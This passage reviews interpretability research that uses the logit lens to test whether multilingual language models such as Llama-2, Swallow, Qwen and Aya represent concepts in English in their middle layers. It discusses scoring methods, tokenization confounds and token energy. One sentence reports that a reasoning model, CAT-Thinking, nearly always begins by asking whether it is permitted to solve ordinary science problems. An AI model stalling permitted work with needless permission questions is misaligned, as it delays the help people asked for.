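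The short pieces make the score less reliable. "Fl" could be the start of "fleur", copied from the prompt, and the byte E8 begins about 4,000 other characters. Wendler and colleagues report that the input language had zero probability throughout the translation task, so copying probably had little effect on the score there.

Some later studies rescale the scores to add up to one. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) uses the raw sums for its probability curves but divides by the total over all candidate languages when calculating entropy or naming a dominant language. In the example, rescaling would give English 0.90 and Chinese 0.10. This makes layers easier to compare but hides how little probability the words have in total. Suppose eight tokens can begin the English word and two can begin the Chinese one. A readout that gives 32,000 tokens equal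 probability would produce raw scores of 0.00025 for English and 0.00006 for Chinese. After rescaling, English would have 80%, although the readout contains no information. Plots of rescaled scores should therefore also show the raw total.

### Words without a token of their own

The score treats all languages alike, but the vocabulary doesn't. These are the repetition and cloze word lists for Llama-2:

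| Language | Words | Single-token words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 139 | 139 | 100% |
| French | 56 | 31 | 55% |
| German | 104 | 45 | 43% |
| Russian | 115 | 15 | 13% |

Every English counterpart is a single token, which can favor English. Suppose the tokenizer splits the Russian word for flower, "цветок", after its first two letters. The vector for "цв" is then shared by every word that starts with those letters, including "цвет" (color). A middle-layer state that represents a flower can point towards the vector for "flower", but there is no vector for the whole Russian word, and the model doesn't have to select "цв" until it is about to output it. The Russian word's probability could therefore stay near zero until the last layers just because of how the tokenizer splits the word.

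Wendler and colleagues suspected something like this, because the English phase was less pronounced where the target language had tokens of its own. Their Estonian results don't fit this explanation neatly. Only 1 of the 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet on the repetition task Estonian overtook English in the intermediate layers, much as Chinese did. Tokenization probably accounts for some of the differences between languages, but not all.

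In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) score the whole word instead of its first token. They read the probability of the first token at a given layer, feed that token to the model, read the probability of the second token at the same layer, and multiply the two probabilities. This let them use pairs such as "原則" and "原则", the Japanese and Chinese words for "principle", which differ only in the second character and so could not be separated by a first-token score.

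Multiplying the probabilities of a word's tokens penalizes words with more tokens. Three tokens with a probability of 0.6 each give a product of 0.22, less than half the score of an English word whose only token has a probability of 0.5. Feeding in the first token to score the next one also gives away part of the answer. Once "原" is in the input, a layer may rank the next character highly even if it showed no sign of the word before "原" was added.

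### Synonym sets and thresholds

Checking for only one translation of a word can miss a correct answer, since "shop" could be "magasin", "boutique" or "commerce" in French. Dumas and colleagues replaced GPT-4's translations with synonym sets from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, and summed the probabilities of the starting tokens of every word in the set.

*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) applies this dataset to 13 languages, mainly to study Aya-23, a Cohere model trained on a more balanced mix of languages. The paper adds a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches.

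Synonym sets make the score less dependent on one translator's choice, but a language with eight listed synonyms has more ways to score than a language with two, and a dictionary may well cover English best. The 0.1 threshold also makes a language at 0.08 look the same as one at zero, so the language would seem to appear suddenly when it passes 0.1.

The study's formula multiplies the unnormalized hidden state by the unembedding matrix. If the code does the same, a language could pass the threshold at a later layer just because the hidden state had grown in magnitude.

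### Scoring text without a known answer

Fixed answers limit a study to single words in artificial prompts. To study ordinary text, researchers have to classify whatever a layer decodes.

In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) let the model write an answer and take each layer's top token at every position in it. They join these tokens into words, pass each word to a program that identifies languages from character statistics, and average the results. Whole words are easier to classify than fragments, but these fragments come from separate readouts. A layer could decode "flow" at one position and "eur" at the next, forming a word that exists in no language. The program would still divide its probability among the languages it knows.

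This rule doesn't depend on meaning either. "The" counts as English just as "flower" does, and an echo of the input counts toward the prompt's language. In BLOOM, Tamo and colleagues found high probabilities for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese up to about layer 10 when the prompt was in that language. Belrose and colleagues found that BLOOM's readouts can echo the input token, which would produce the same pattern. The readouts in BLOOM's middle layers were ambiguous and varied a lot, so they are even harder to interpret.

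In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) checked the meaning of the decoded tokens. They had each model generate 720 sentences and looked for the English equivalent of every generated word among those tokens. They reported words spelled the same in both languages separately, such as the Dutch "water", because a match on such a word doesn't show which language the token belongs to. A model with many layers gives dozens of readouts per word, so some matches may be accidental. Searching for Spanish equivalents in the same way would help estimate how many.

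#### Masks by script or function word

A mask is a fixed list of tokens whose probabilities the analyst adds up. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used masks for scripts, such as Latin or Cyrillic, and for function words, such as articles and prepositions, that exist only in English. They also used masks for letters that only one of two related languages has, such as the Norwegian "ø" and the Swedish "ö", partly because language identification can be unreliable on short texts in closely related languages.

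Masks can be used without knowing the answer, but each has its own baseline. When Gemma-3-4B translated from English into Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, Latin script had about half the probability through layer 15 and rose to 0.94 by layer 19. English function words had a probability of 0.012 at layer 16, which rose to 0.47 at layer 22 and fell to 0.03 by layer 33. An analyst who treated Latin script as a sign of English would have detected English before the function words became probable, and even more strongly at the end, when the model was about to write Norwegian.

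Latin letters can also spell words from languages that normally use another script. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) found romanized fragments of such words in the readouts of late layers. The label "non-English" is also too broad to identify a language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) sorted the top five tokens at each layer into English and non-English to study reasoning in Japanese, but manual inspection showed that many of the non-English tokens in two of its three models were Chinese.

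A function-word mask avoids these confusions but doesn't detect the concept itself. On the "fleur" prompt it would not count "flower", so it would miss the best-known example of an English pivot. The choice of words matters because Schut and colleagues found that nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while in two of their models prepositions and articles rarely did.

#### Continuations from a middle layer

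Bayazit and colleagues tested a method that gives the language identifier more text. They started from hidden states around the middle of a prompt, decoded a short continuation from an intermediate layer, and passed it to GlotLID, a program that recognizes many languages. To decode, they either took the top token at each step or drew five random samples from the most likely tokens.

A phrase is easier to classify than a single token, but its tokens are not independent evidence of its language. Once the layer produces an English word, that word becomes context for the next, which is then likely to be English too. A small initial preference for English could therefore produce an entirely English phrase. The plain lens gave English much more probability under this rule than when Bayazit and colleagues scored known answers.

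### Controls

English should not be the source or target language, or appear in the examples or labels. Bayazit and colleagues excluded it this way but still scored it as a candidate. Trinley and colleagues plot a translation from English for their three models, so English words in the models' middle layers may come from the input and aren't evidence of a pivot.

A study also needs words that should not appear. For the "fleur" prompt, an analyst could score "flower", "bread", and the German words for both. If only "flower" rises, the readout favors the English word for this concept. If "bread" rises as well, the lens probably favors English whatever the prompt. If the German word for flower rises with "flower", the state may represent the concept in a form close to the words for it in several languages. The four words should be similar in frequency and in number of starting tokens.

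To check the effect of tokenization, the analyst can repeat the test with only single-token words. For Russian in Llama-2, that would leave 15 words, too few for a precise estimate, so a model with more Russian tokens would be better. Prompts that the model gets wrong should be analyzed separately. Llama-2-7B never answered the Estonian cloze prompts correctly, although English words still appeared in its intermediate readouts. Those words can't show how the model arrives at an Estonian answer.

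Prompts that share an answer are not independent. Wendler and colleagues' translation results for Chinese combine 353 prompts from three source languages, and the same Chinese word can be the answer to up to three of them. Confidence intervals computed as if the prompts were independent are likely to be too narrow. Resampling by answer word, keeping each word's prompts together, would correct this.

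Every model in a comparison has to be tested with the same list of candidate languages. When Bayazit and colleagues expanded their list from 9 languages to 21, the top language generally had a smaller share and more often differed from the language of the prompt.

Fitting Jacobian lenses on several languages, as recommended above, matters because the fitting language can change the top token. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) fitted one lens for Ministral-3-8B, an open model, on 100 English texts and another on 100 Chinese texts. The two lenses gave different top tokens on 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language gave different top tokens on only 1% to 10%.

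## The English detour in Llama-2

Wendler and colleagues used the three tasks to run the first test, on Llama-2, of a common assumption about language models. They quote one example of it, a 2023 news report from the Estonian broadcaster ERR that described a language model as thinking in English and translating into Estonian at the last moment.

Meta trained Llama-2 on two trillion tokens of text, 89.7% of it English. German made up only 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%, but that is still 3.4 billion and 2.6 billion tokens, enough for the model to answer simple questions in both languages. Llama-2 comes in three sizes: 7B (32 layers), 13B (40 layers) and 70B (80 layers), where B stands for billions of parameters.

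### English first, then Chinese

The main results come from prompts with Chinese answers. At every layer, Wendler and colleagues measured the probability of the correct Chinese word and that of its English counterpart, then averaged each over all prompts.

In all three models, on both the translation and cloze tasks, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined. The Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook the English word's near the end and rose steeply over the last five layers. Prompts with German, French and Russian answers gave similar curves.

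These curves are averages, so they don't show what happens on any one prompt. An average of 0.5 for English could mean that the English word has a probability of one half on every prompt, or nearly 1 on half the prompts and nearly 0 on the rest. A gradual decline in the average could likewise come from abrupt switches that happen at different layers on different prompts.

Bayazit and colleagues repeated the three tasks on the 7B model, using 16,146 prompts for translation into nine languages, including Arabic, Finnish, Hindi and Turkish. The correct words again became visible only in later layers. In translation, the English word often kept a fairly high probability even though English was neither the source nor the target language.

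### Three phases in the 70B model

For translation into Chinese, Wendler and colleagues divided the largest model's layers into three phases. Token energy measures how closely a hidden state lines up with the vectors in the unembedding matrix.

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Dominant language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
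| 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

An entropy of 14 bits corresponds to an even choice among about 16,000 tokens, half of Llama-2's vocabulary, while 1 to 2 bits corresponds to an even choice among two to four. The readout therefore narrows to a few candidates at about the depth where English appears. Entropy rises slightly again during the switch to Chinese, as expected when two words share the probability.

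The boundaries in the table are approximate. Robert West, who heads the lab behind the study, says in EPFL's news item *Does Artificial Intelligence work in English?* that Chinese was more likely than English only in the last four to five layers. The table's last row covers ten layers, so the switch from English to Chinese probably takes up about the first half of them.

Wendler and colleagues also mapped the paths of the 70B model's hidden states as it translated from German to Chinese. They defined the distance between a hidden state and a token as the negative logarithm of the token's probability in the readout, then placed states and tokens on a plane so that the distances matched as closely as possible. The English and Chinese answers formed separate clusters, and the paths passed through the English cluster before reaching the Chinese one.

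The map uses the same readouts as the curves, so it isn't independent evidence of a detour. But its clusters also suggest that a middle-layer state raises the probability of English words in general, as well as the English word for the concept in the prompt.

### Token energy

A readout reflects only the part of a hidden state that lines up with token vectors. To estimate the size of this part, Wendler and colleagues compared the state with every token vector using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. For a vocabulary of $v$ tokens, the squared token energy of a state $h$ is

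$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{t}\cos^2(h, u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t}\cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

The numerator is the average squared cosine between the state and the token vectors. The denominator is the same average for pairs of token vectors. Energy is about 1 when a state is as close to the vocabulary as a typical token vector is, and 0 when it is at right angles to every token vector. Because the cosines are squared, a state that points directly away from a token vector also counts as close to it.

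In the toy model from the earlier sections, the vectors for "flower" and "花" lie along the first two coordinates. The calculation must exclude the zero vector for "the" because it has no direction. With the two remaining tokens, $E^2$ is the share of the state's squared length in those coordinates. It is 0.003 for the early state, 0.53 for the middle state and 0.91 for the late one, which gives energies of 0.06, 0.73 and 0.95. The remaining 47% of the middle state's squared length lies in the third coordinate, which affects the two words' logits only through normalization.

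#### How much of the state the lens leaves out

The percentages for Llama-2 are values of $E$, which have to be squared to estimate shares of the state. An energy of 20% gives an $E^2$ of 4%, and an energy of 30% gives 9%. If the token vectors filled one subspace evenly and left the rest of the space empty, $E^2$ would be exactly the share of the state's squared length inside that subspace. In this idealized case, 96% of a middle-phase state's squared length would lie outside the subspace, where the logit lens can't show it.

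The real token vectors span the whole space, so every direction affects at least some logits. But they span it unevenly, and much of a state can still lie in directions that barely change the logits.

It may seem odd that a readout can be so confident when it depends on so little of the state. The explanation is that the vectors are long. After normalization, a state in the 70B model has a length of $\sqrt{8192}$, or about 90.5, if we ignore the learned scale. The token vectors have an average length of 1.52. A typical logit is then

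$$z_t \approx 90.5 \times 1.52 \times \cos(h, u_t) \approx 138\cos(h, u_t)$$

If every other token had a logit of zero, "flower" would need a logit of about 10.4 to reach a probability of one half. A cosine of 0.075 between the state and the vector for "flower" is enough to produce that logit. The angle between them would be almost 86 degrees, and only 0.6% of the state's squared length would lie in the direction of "flower", but the readout would still put "flower" far ahead of every other token.

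#### Judging whether 20% is low

Even a random direction has a nonzero energy. Its average squared cosine with any token vector is 1/8,192, and dividing this by the denominator of the formula gives its squared energy. An analyst can compute this baseline from the unembedding matrix alone. Without it, the analyst can't tell whether an energy of 20% means that the states are less aligned with the token vectors than a random direction would be, or about equally aligned.

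Directions that many token vectors share cause another problem. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* found that one direction in Llama-2's unembedding matrix is much stronger than all the others and closely tracks token frequency. If many token vectors have a large component along this direction, a state can gain energy by moving along it without getting closer to any particular word.

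Hidden states can share directions too. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) warn that the states of many models lie in a narrow cone, which makes any two of them look similar. Across six representative models, the average cosine between randomly chosen states ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. Llama-2 wasn't among these models, but the warning applies to any measure built on cosines. Recomputing token energy after removing the strongest shared directions would show how much of the rise from 20% to 30% depends on them.

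### Translation into English, or concepts close to English

The results can be read in two ways. On the translation reading, the model turns "fleur" into the English word, works with that word and translates it into Chinese at the end. On the concept-space reading, the middle layers represent the word's meaning in a language-neutral form, and the English word's vector happens to be nearest to it.

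Wendler and colleagues prefer the concept-space reading. They propose that the first phase combines tokens into words and larger units, producing states largely at right angles to the token vectors. In the second phase, the state represents a concept together with its context and the target language. It lies close to the words for that concept in several languages, and closest to the English one because most of the training text was English. The third phase converts the concept into a word in the target language and discards information that doesn't help predict the next token.

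They illustrate this with a sphere in three dimensions. One axis stands for language, with English on the left and Chinese on the right. Another stands for the concept, and the third for everything else. Token vectors have no component on the third axis, and English token vectors have a larger component on the concept axis than Chinese ones.

Some invented numbers show how this can produce an English readout. Let the axes be language, concept and everything else, in that order, and give "flower" the vector (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and "花" the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). The state (0, 0.5, 0.87) has no language component. Its dot product is 0.4 with "flower" and 0.3 with "花", so "flower" ranks first. Adding just over 0.07 on the language axis puts "花" ahead. In this picture, the model can switch to Chinese in the late layers by taking a small step along the language axis, without translating an English word.

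A state that does have an English component, such as (−0.3, 0.5, 0.81), also puts "flower" first, so the top token can't distinguish the two states. A very high probability for English doesn't show that the state is strongly English either, because softmax magnifies small differences. With the vector lengths of the 70B model, a cosine of 0.08 with "flower" and 0.06 with "花" makes "flower" about 16 times as probable, even though the angles differ by about one degree.

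The main argument for the concept-space reading is the energy curve. If the model produced the English word around layer 50 in the same way as it produces the Chinese word at layer 80, token energy should rise in both places. It stays flat through the English phase and rises only with the switch to Chinese. The middle states must also contain more than an English word, since the model still has to answer in Chinese. Wendler and colleagues conclude that the model's common language is concepts biased towards English, and that English is a pivot in a semantic rather than purely lexical sense.

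The two readings have different implications for bias. If the model worked with English words alone, it could lose distinctions for which English has no word. A concept space could preserve those distinctions in directions that the readout misses, though its concepts might still be closer to English ones than to French or Chinese ones. Wendler and colleagues suggest testing for such effects with experiments from psycholinguistics, for instance on concepts whose emotional associations differ between languages.

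### Why the lens results can't settle the question

Energy averages over the whole vocabulary, so a single word hardly changes it. Suppose a middle-phase state has an energy of 20%, and we add enough of the direction for "flower" to give that word a probability of one half. As calculated above, this takes 0.6% of the squared length. If the rest of the state is unrelated to the word, $E^2$ rises from 4% to about 4.5%, and energy from 20% to about 21%, which would barely show on a plot. The flat curve is good evidence that the middle states contain much besides the English word, but the model could still have selected that word.

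By the same estimate, producing the Chinese word doesn't require a rise to 30%. As Wendler and colleagues suggest, the rise more likely comes from the network removing other information at the end. Removing it would be useful whether the model had been working with concepts or with English words. Low energy also can't show that a state belongs to no language, since energy is only 30% even at the last layer, where the model is about to output Chinese.

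Prompts with English answers can separate these possibilities. If energy rises because the model is translating out of English, it should rise earlier or less steeply for English answers than for Chinese ones, since a model already working in English has nothing left to translate. If it rises just as late and as steeply for English answers, translation out of English does not explain the rise.

The clusters on the map are hard to explain with the simplest version of the concept-space reading. A language-neutral representation of a flower should favor "flower" over "花", but it has no obvious reason to favor unrelated English words too. A general increase in the probability of English words would make more sense if the states had an English component. It would also make sense if the lens favored English on every prompt, which is why section 3 recommends adding up average probabilities by language.

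The contents of the invisible part are also uncertain. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* studied them in Llama-2-13B, using ordinary English text. Its "dark" directions, the 5% with the least effect on the logits, matter mainly at the first token, where they support attention sinks. Removing the next-weakest 25% of directions after layer 12 raised the model's average loss only from 2.47 to 2.74 nats. So part of what the lens misses has a function unrelated to meaning, and another part has a modest effect on English predictions. The experiment didn't involve translation, where the same directions might matter more.

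Even if an English word appears clearly at the last position, the model might not depend on it. The French word remains in the prompt, and attention heads in later layers can still read its hidden states. The model could rank "flower" first at layer 50 and then compute "花" directly from "fleur".

All four original authors acknowledge this limitation in a follow-up with Clément Dumas. *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* (Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) calls the logit lens analysis purely observational and uses activation patching instead, which supports separate representations of concept and language. The disagreement has nevertheless continued. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, count Schut and colleagues among those who hold that models reason in English in their middle layers, and Wendler and colleagues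 among those who argue for a conceptual space.

### The exception of Chinese repetition

On the repetition task, the model only has to copy a word. The probability of English still rose first for German, French and Russian words, though less clearly than on the other tasks. Chinese was the exception in the main experiments, where its probability rose together with that of English or faster.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that recognizing the task as copying may require some understanding of meaning, which would explain why most languages have an English phase at all. They attribute the Chinese exception to tokenization, but Estonian, as the previous section noted, behaved much the same way even though almost none of its words are single tokens.

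Later research on copying suggests another explanation. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, identified two groups of attention heads in Llama-2-7B. Token induction heads copy the next token regardless of what it means, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word. They tested each group by replacing its heads' outputs with averages and giving the model lists of words to copy or translate. Without the concept heads, the model got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy. Without the token heads, it failed to copy random tokens but could still copy English words. With 32 token heads disabled, it paraphrased sentences that it should have repeated exactly.

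If both routes are active on a repetition prompt, the token heads could raise the probability of "花" directly while the concept heads raise that of "flower" at the same time. This might also explain the Estonian result, since Llama-2-7B is so weak in Estonian that it completed none of the cloze prompts and may have had to copy Estonian words token by token. The explanation is incomplete, though, because token heads could equally copy the first token of a German or Russian word, yet the English word still appeared first in those languages.

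Feucht and colleagues don't discuss the Chinese exception, so the connection is a conjecture. A straightforward test would be to disable the token heads and run the repetition prompts again. If the conjecture is right, Chinese should then rise after English, as it does in translation.

### Simple tasks, few models and 8-bit weights

All three tasks require a single common word in an artificial format. Wendler and colleagues call them toy-like and recommend a wider range, including culturally sensitive problems. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) tested Llama-2 on factual questions, which are less artificial, and used a language identification program to classify the top ten tokens at each layer. English dominated the middle-to-upper layers, even for questions in Chinese. The English phase therefore extends to factual recall, although scoring isolated tokens by language has the weaknesses described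 in the previous section.

The Estonian results show that the pattern doesn't require much training data in the target language. The 7B model translated into Estonian much less reliably than into the main languages, but its readouts still favored the correct English word first and moved to Estonian only in the final layers.

Outside the Llama-2 family, Wendler and colleagues tested only Mistral-7B, using the three tasks in Chinese. The results were consistent with Llama-2's, which they say points to the universality of the findings. One additional model of similar size and design is weak support for such a broad claim, and it can't show what happens in models trained on a more balanced mix of languages.

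The experiments ran the Llama-2 models with 8-bit quantization, which saves memory by rounding the numbers in the computation. Rounding could change the order of two words with nearly equal probabilities and move a crossover by about a layer, but it is unlikely to have created an English phase that appears in several languages and at all three model sizes. Running the 7B model at 16-bit precision would take little compute and could confirm this.

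## Which models, languages and tasks show a pivot

If English appears in Llama-2's middle layers because 90% of its training text was English, a model with a different training mix should show other languages there. Researchers have tested this on models trained on more Japanese, Chinese or mixed text, and on models that write code. English appears in the middle layers of most of them. Training data explains many of the exceptions, but its effect is hard to isolate because a new training mix often comes with a new tokenizer, and results are hard to compare because almost every study scores languages differently.

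### Three models with different amounts of Japanese

In 2024, Zhong and colleagues compared three models with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers each. Llama-2 is English-centered. Swallow is Llama-2 after further training on 100 billion tokens, 90% Japanese and 10% English. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens, half English and half Japanese. The prompts followed Wendler and colleagues' three tasks, with 166 phrases in Japanese, Chinese, French and English.

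When the answer was Japanese, Llama-2 again went through English. Swallow's middle layers gave noticeable probability to Japanese as well. In LLM-jp, Japanese dominated, and English almost disappeared on the repetition and cloze tasks.

LLM-jp's training mix lists neither French nor Chinese. In its middle-layer readouts, Japanese was much more probable than English before a Chinese answer, and English was more probable than Japanese before a French one. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a model with two strong languages uses the one closer to the target language.

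Shared spelling could produce the same pattern. The Japanese "原則" and the Chinese "原则" start with the same character, so a state that is about to produce the Chinese word also raises the score of the first part of the Japanese word. Similarly, the English "principle" and the French "principe" share their first seven letters. Filtering out words that share a starting token with their English or Japanese counterpart would show how much of the effect remains.

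Swallow didn't follow the rule when translating between French and Chinese. It gave Japanese more probability when the answer was French. Zhong and colleagues suggest that Swallow's training text may have contained French–Chinese word pairs, but say this is hard to verify.

#### Total share of the training text

About 86% of Swallow's training text was English and only 4% was Japanese, counting the two trillion tokens used to train Llama-2, but Japanese still competed with English in its middle layers. The text a model trained on last seems to matter more than each language's overall share of the training text.

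However, the models also have different tokenizers, with vocabularies of 32,000 tokens for Llama-2, 43,176 for Swallow and 96,867 for LLM-jp. Llama-2's tokenizer splits many Japanese characters into three bytes, so a two-character word can take six tokens. Because Zhong and colleagues' product score penalizes long token strings, part of the increase in Japanese from Llama-2 to Swallow could come from Swallow's shorter token strings.

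One example suggests that the difference goes beyond word choice. Zhong and colleagues asked the models in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan. Llama-2's middle layers favored "nine" or "September", the usual American answer, and the correct "four" appeared only later. In Swallow, "nine" appeared once, at layer 36, and in LLM-jp it didn't appear at all. But LLM-jp's early readouts contained other wrong numbers, such as "eight". Zhong and colleagues attribute these to the disorder of early layers, and Swallow's single "nine" could likewise be noise.

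They also looked at how Swallow switches from English to Japanese. English typically peaked around layer 25, so they subtracted the state at layer 26 from the final state and averaged the difference over 30 word pairs. Adding this average to a state at layer 26 changed the top tokens from English to Japanese. The change was concentrated in a few coordinates, which they take to represent language identity. Some of these may be outlier dimensions, since the average includes everything the last layers usually add, whether or not it relates to language. Repeating the calculation on prompts with English answers would show which coordinates change even when the output stays in English.

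### Further training with the same tokenizer

Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *OpenSeal*, avoid the tokenizer problem by comparing two versions of OLMo 2 7B, an open English-language model with 32 layers. Both were trained on another 34.7 billion tokens, a quarter of which was English text like that in OLMo's earlier training, included to prevent forgetting. The rest was English sentences paired with translations into ten Asian languages for one version, and unpaired text in those ten languages for the other.

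Nguyen and colleagues applied the logit lens to both versions throughout training, using the Chinese cloze task. Below layer 20, neither Chinese nor English had meaningful probability. Around layer 24, English dominated in both versions at every stage of training. The versions differed near layer 30, where Chinese rose sharply early in training in the version with unpaired text but overtook English only near the end in the version with paired sentences.

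Both versions were trained on roughly 2.5 billion tokens of Chinese, which changed the last few layers but did not remove the English phase. This is compatible with the Swallow result, because Swallow's training on 90 billion tokens of Japanese differed in both amount and type.

The version with the stronger English phase translated better. Its average BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, was 31.1 from English and 38.0 into English, compared with 24.2 and 30.2 for the other version. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the English readouts may reflect better transfer between languages. A simpler explanation is that this version was trained on more English. Counting the English halves of the sentence pairs, English made up about 50% of its additional training data, compared with 25% for the other version.

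A third version could separate these explanations. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on the same English text but replaced the translations with unrelated text in the same languages. Its score for translation from English fell to 22.0. They don't report lens results for it, but if its English phase is as strong as that of the version trained on real pairs, the amount of English is the likely cause.

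### A balanced model and one adapted to Chinese

Trinley and colleagues compared Aya-23-8B with Llama-3.1-8B and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B on 54 translation tasks. Only about 8% of Llama 3.1's training tokens were multilingual. Chinese-LLaMA's developers trained a Llama-2 model further on Chinese and added about 20,000 tokens to its vocabulary. Cohere has not published Aya's training mix, so outsiders don't know how balanced it is.

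In translation from English to Chinese, Aya's readouts contained several languages between layers 20 and 27 of 32, including Japanese, which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Llama 3.1's readouts were mostly English until the final layers. Chinese-LLaMA's were Chinese in most layers, even though the prompt contained English words.

Because English is the source language, the Japanese that the logit lens shows in Aya is more informative than the English. Trinley and colleagues attribute the Japanese to relationships between languages, but Chinese and Japanese belong to different families. Their shared characters and vocabulary are a more likely explanation, as with LLM-jp.

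To compare the models statistically, Trinley and colleagues measured the area under each language's probability curve. Aya differed significantly from Llama 3.1 for 8 of the 13 languages, though English was still its strongest language. The output language affected the curves for 12 languages and the input language for only 7. Some of that gap is unavoidable because the area includes the final layers, where any model that translates correctly must favor the output language. Leaving out the last few layers would make the comparison fairer.

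### English readouts before English answers

An English word in the middle layers indicates a pivot only if the model's output is in another language. Tamo and colleagues found that Alibaba's 64-layer Qwen-3-32B favored English until about layer 55 on questions in five other languages. The smaller Qwen-3-8B favored English at most layers, and only French partly recovered, after layer 25.

These models often answered in English. On a multiple-choice exam in six languages, Qwen-3-32B used the intended language in 45% of its responses. When the instructions were in English and only the question was in another language, that share fell to 8%, although accuracy rose from 52% to 61%. Many of the English readouts must therefore come from responses written in English. Separating the responses by output language would show whether English also comes first when Qwen answers in Japanese or Arabic.

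Fine-tuning only Qwen's last two layers raised the 8% to almost 100%. Afterwards, the readouts still favored English through the middle of the network, and the intended language became dominant only in the late layers. The earlier layers were frozen, so their readouts could hardly have changed much. But the result shows that the last two layers are enough to turn states that decode as English into answers in another language.

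BLOOM-7.1B showed the opposite pattern. With non-English prompts, English stayed below 0.1 at every layer, and the prompt's language recovered strongly after layer 20 of 30. BLOOM's multilingual training might explain this, or the lens might be repeating the input on this model.

### The first token of Japanese reasoning

*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* follows Qwen-3-8B through two further stages of training. The project that produced the earlier Swallow model continued its training on Japanese text to make Qwen-3-Swallow-8B. CyberAgent, a Japanese company, then used reinforcement learning to produce CAT-Thinking, which reasons in Japanese even when the question is in English.

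*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* reports readouts for the first token of the written reasoning, using 50 prompts from most datasets and 30 from a math competition. On English science questions, Qwen-3 shifted to English at an earlier layer than Swallow and CAT-Thinking. Those two had similar curves until the last few layers, where Swallow moved to English and CAT-Thinking to non-English tokens. This matched the output, in which CAT-Thinking reasoned in Japanese on all of these questions and the other two models on none.

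Swallow and CAT-Thinking can have similar curves even with different languages in their middle layers, because the score counts both Japanese and Chinese as non-English. CAT-Thinking's tokens looked mostly Japanese from the early layers, unlike Swallow's.

Continued training on Japanese text also appears to have been necessary for the final stage. When the researcher applied the same kind of reward to Qwen-3-8B directly, only 3.1% of its reasoning contained Japanese after 15,000 steps, while the model based on Swallow reached 100% within a few hundred steps.

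Taking the readout at the first token weakens the lens result, because 99.6% of CAT-Thinking's responses to the science questions open with a question about whether it is permitted to solve this type of problem. The model acquired this pattern during reinforcement learning. The readout therefore largely shows preparation for a stock Japanese phrase. Readouts from the middle of a calculation would give better evidence about the language of the reasoning itself.

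### Depth of the switch in current models

Qian and Scherrer tested three newer open models in November 2026: Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B. They copied the hidden state at the last position from one translation prompt into another and checked whether the output changed. The layer at which this began to work depended on what they were trying to change:

| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Transfer of content | Choice between related languages |
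|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

At the last position, an English signal took effect one layer before the meaning of the particular sentence did. This does not fit easily with the simplest account of a pivot, in which the model first settles on an English word for the concept. The state may instead first favor English output in general and then acquire the content. In Gemma, copying from a prompt with a German target worked at about the same depth as copying from one with an English target, so well-represented languages in Latin script may share the early signal.

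The evidence for the last column is weaker. In Gemma, copying changed the output from Nynorsk to Swedish in at most 12% of cases and from Ukrainian to Russian in at most 8%. The logit lens results support the same depth, though. When Gemma translated from English to Russian, Cyrillic tokens had a total probability of 0.05 to 0.10 through layer 23, then 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33. The probability of Chinese characters also rose at layer 24. These prompts had English source text, so they are better evidence for when the target language appears than for where the English comes from.

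### Latin letters before other scripts

Some middle-layer readouts are in neither English nor the target script. *RomanLens* (2025) examines whether models pass through romanized forms of words, spelled in Latin letters, before producing them in their native script. *The Latin Substrate* extends this to transliteration, where the model changes a word's script but not its language.

In one example, Llama-2-13B converts the Malayalam word for "tiger", pronounced "kaduva", into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Between layers 20 and 40, the readouts contain "ka", "adu" and "va" before the corresponding Devanagari characters appear. These fragments match the sounds of the Malayalam word, so the model isn't going through the English word "tiger".

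The researchers repeated the task with more than 130 words and five target scripts on five models, including Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-Expanse-32B. At each of the last ten layers, they counted how often a romanized piece of the word was the top token with a probability above 0.1. Such pieces appeared with every target script, and more often than *RomanLens* had found in translation, repetition and cloze tasks. The task therefore affects what the middle layers show, because transliteration depends on sound, which Latin letters can spell, while translation depends on meaning.

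Tokenization could contribute to this result too. Llama 3's tokenizer splits Devanagari characters into bytes, which are unreadable by themselves, while "ka" and "va" have their own tokens. Short Latin pieces also occur in many unrelated words. Counting romanized pieces of a different word of the same length would give a baseline for chance matches.

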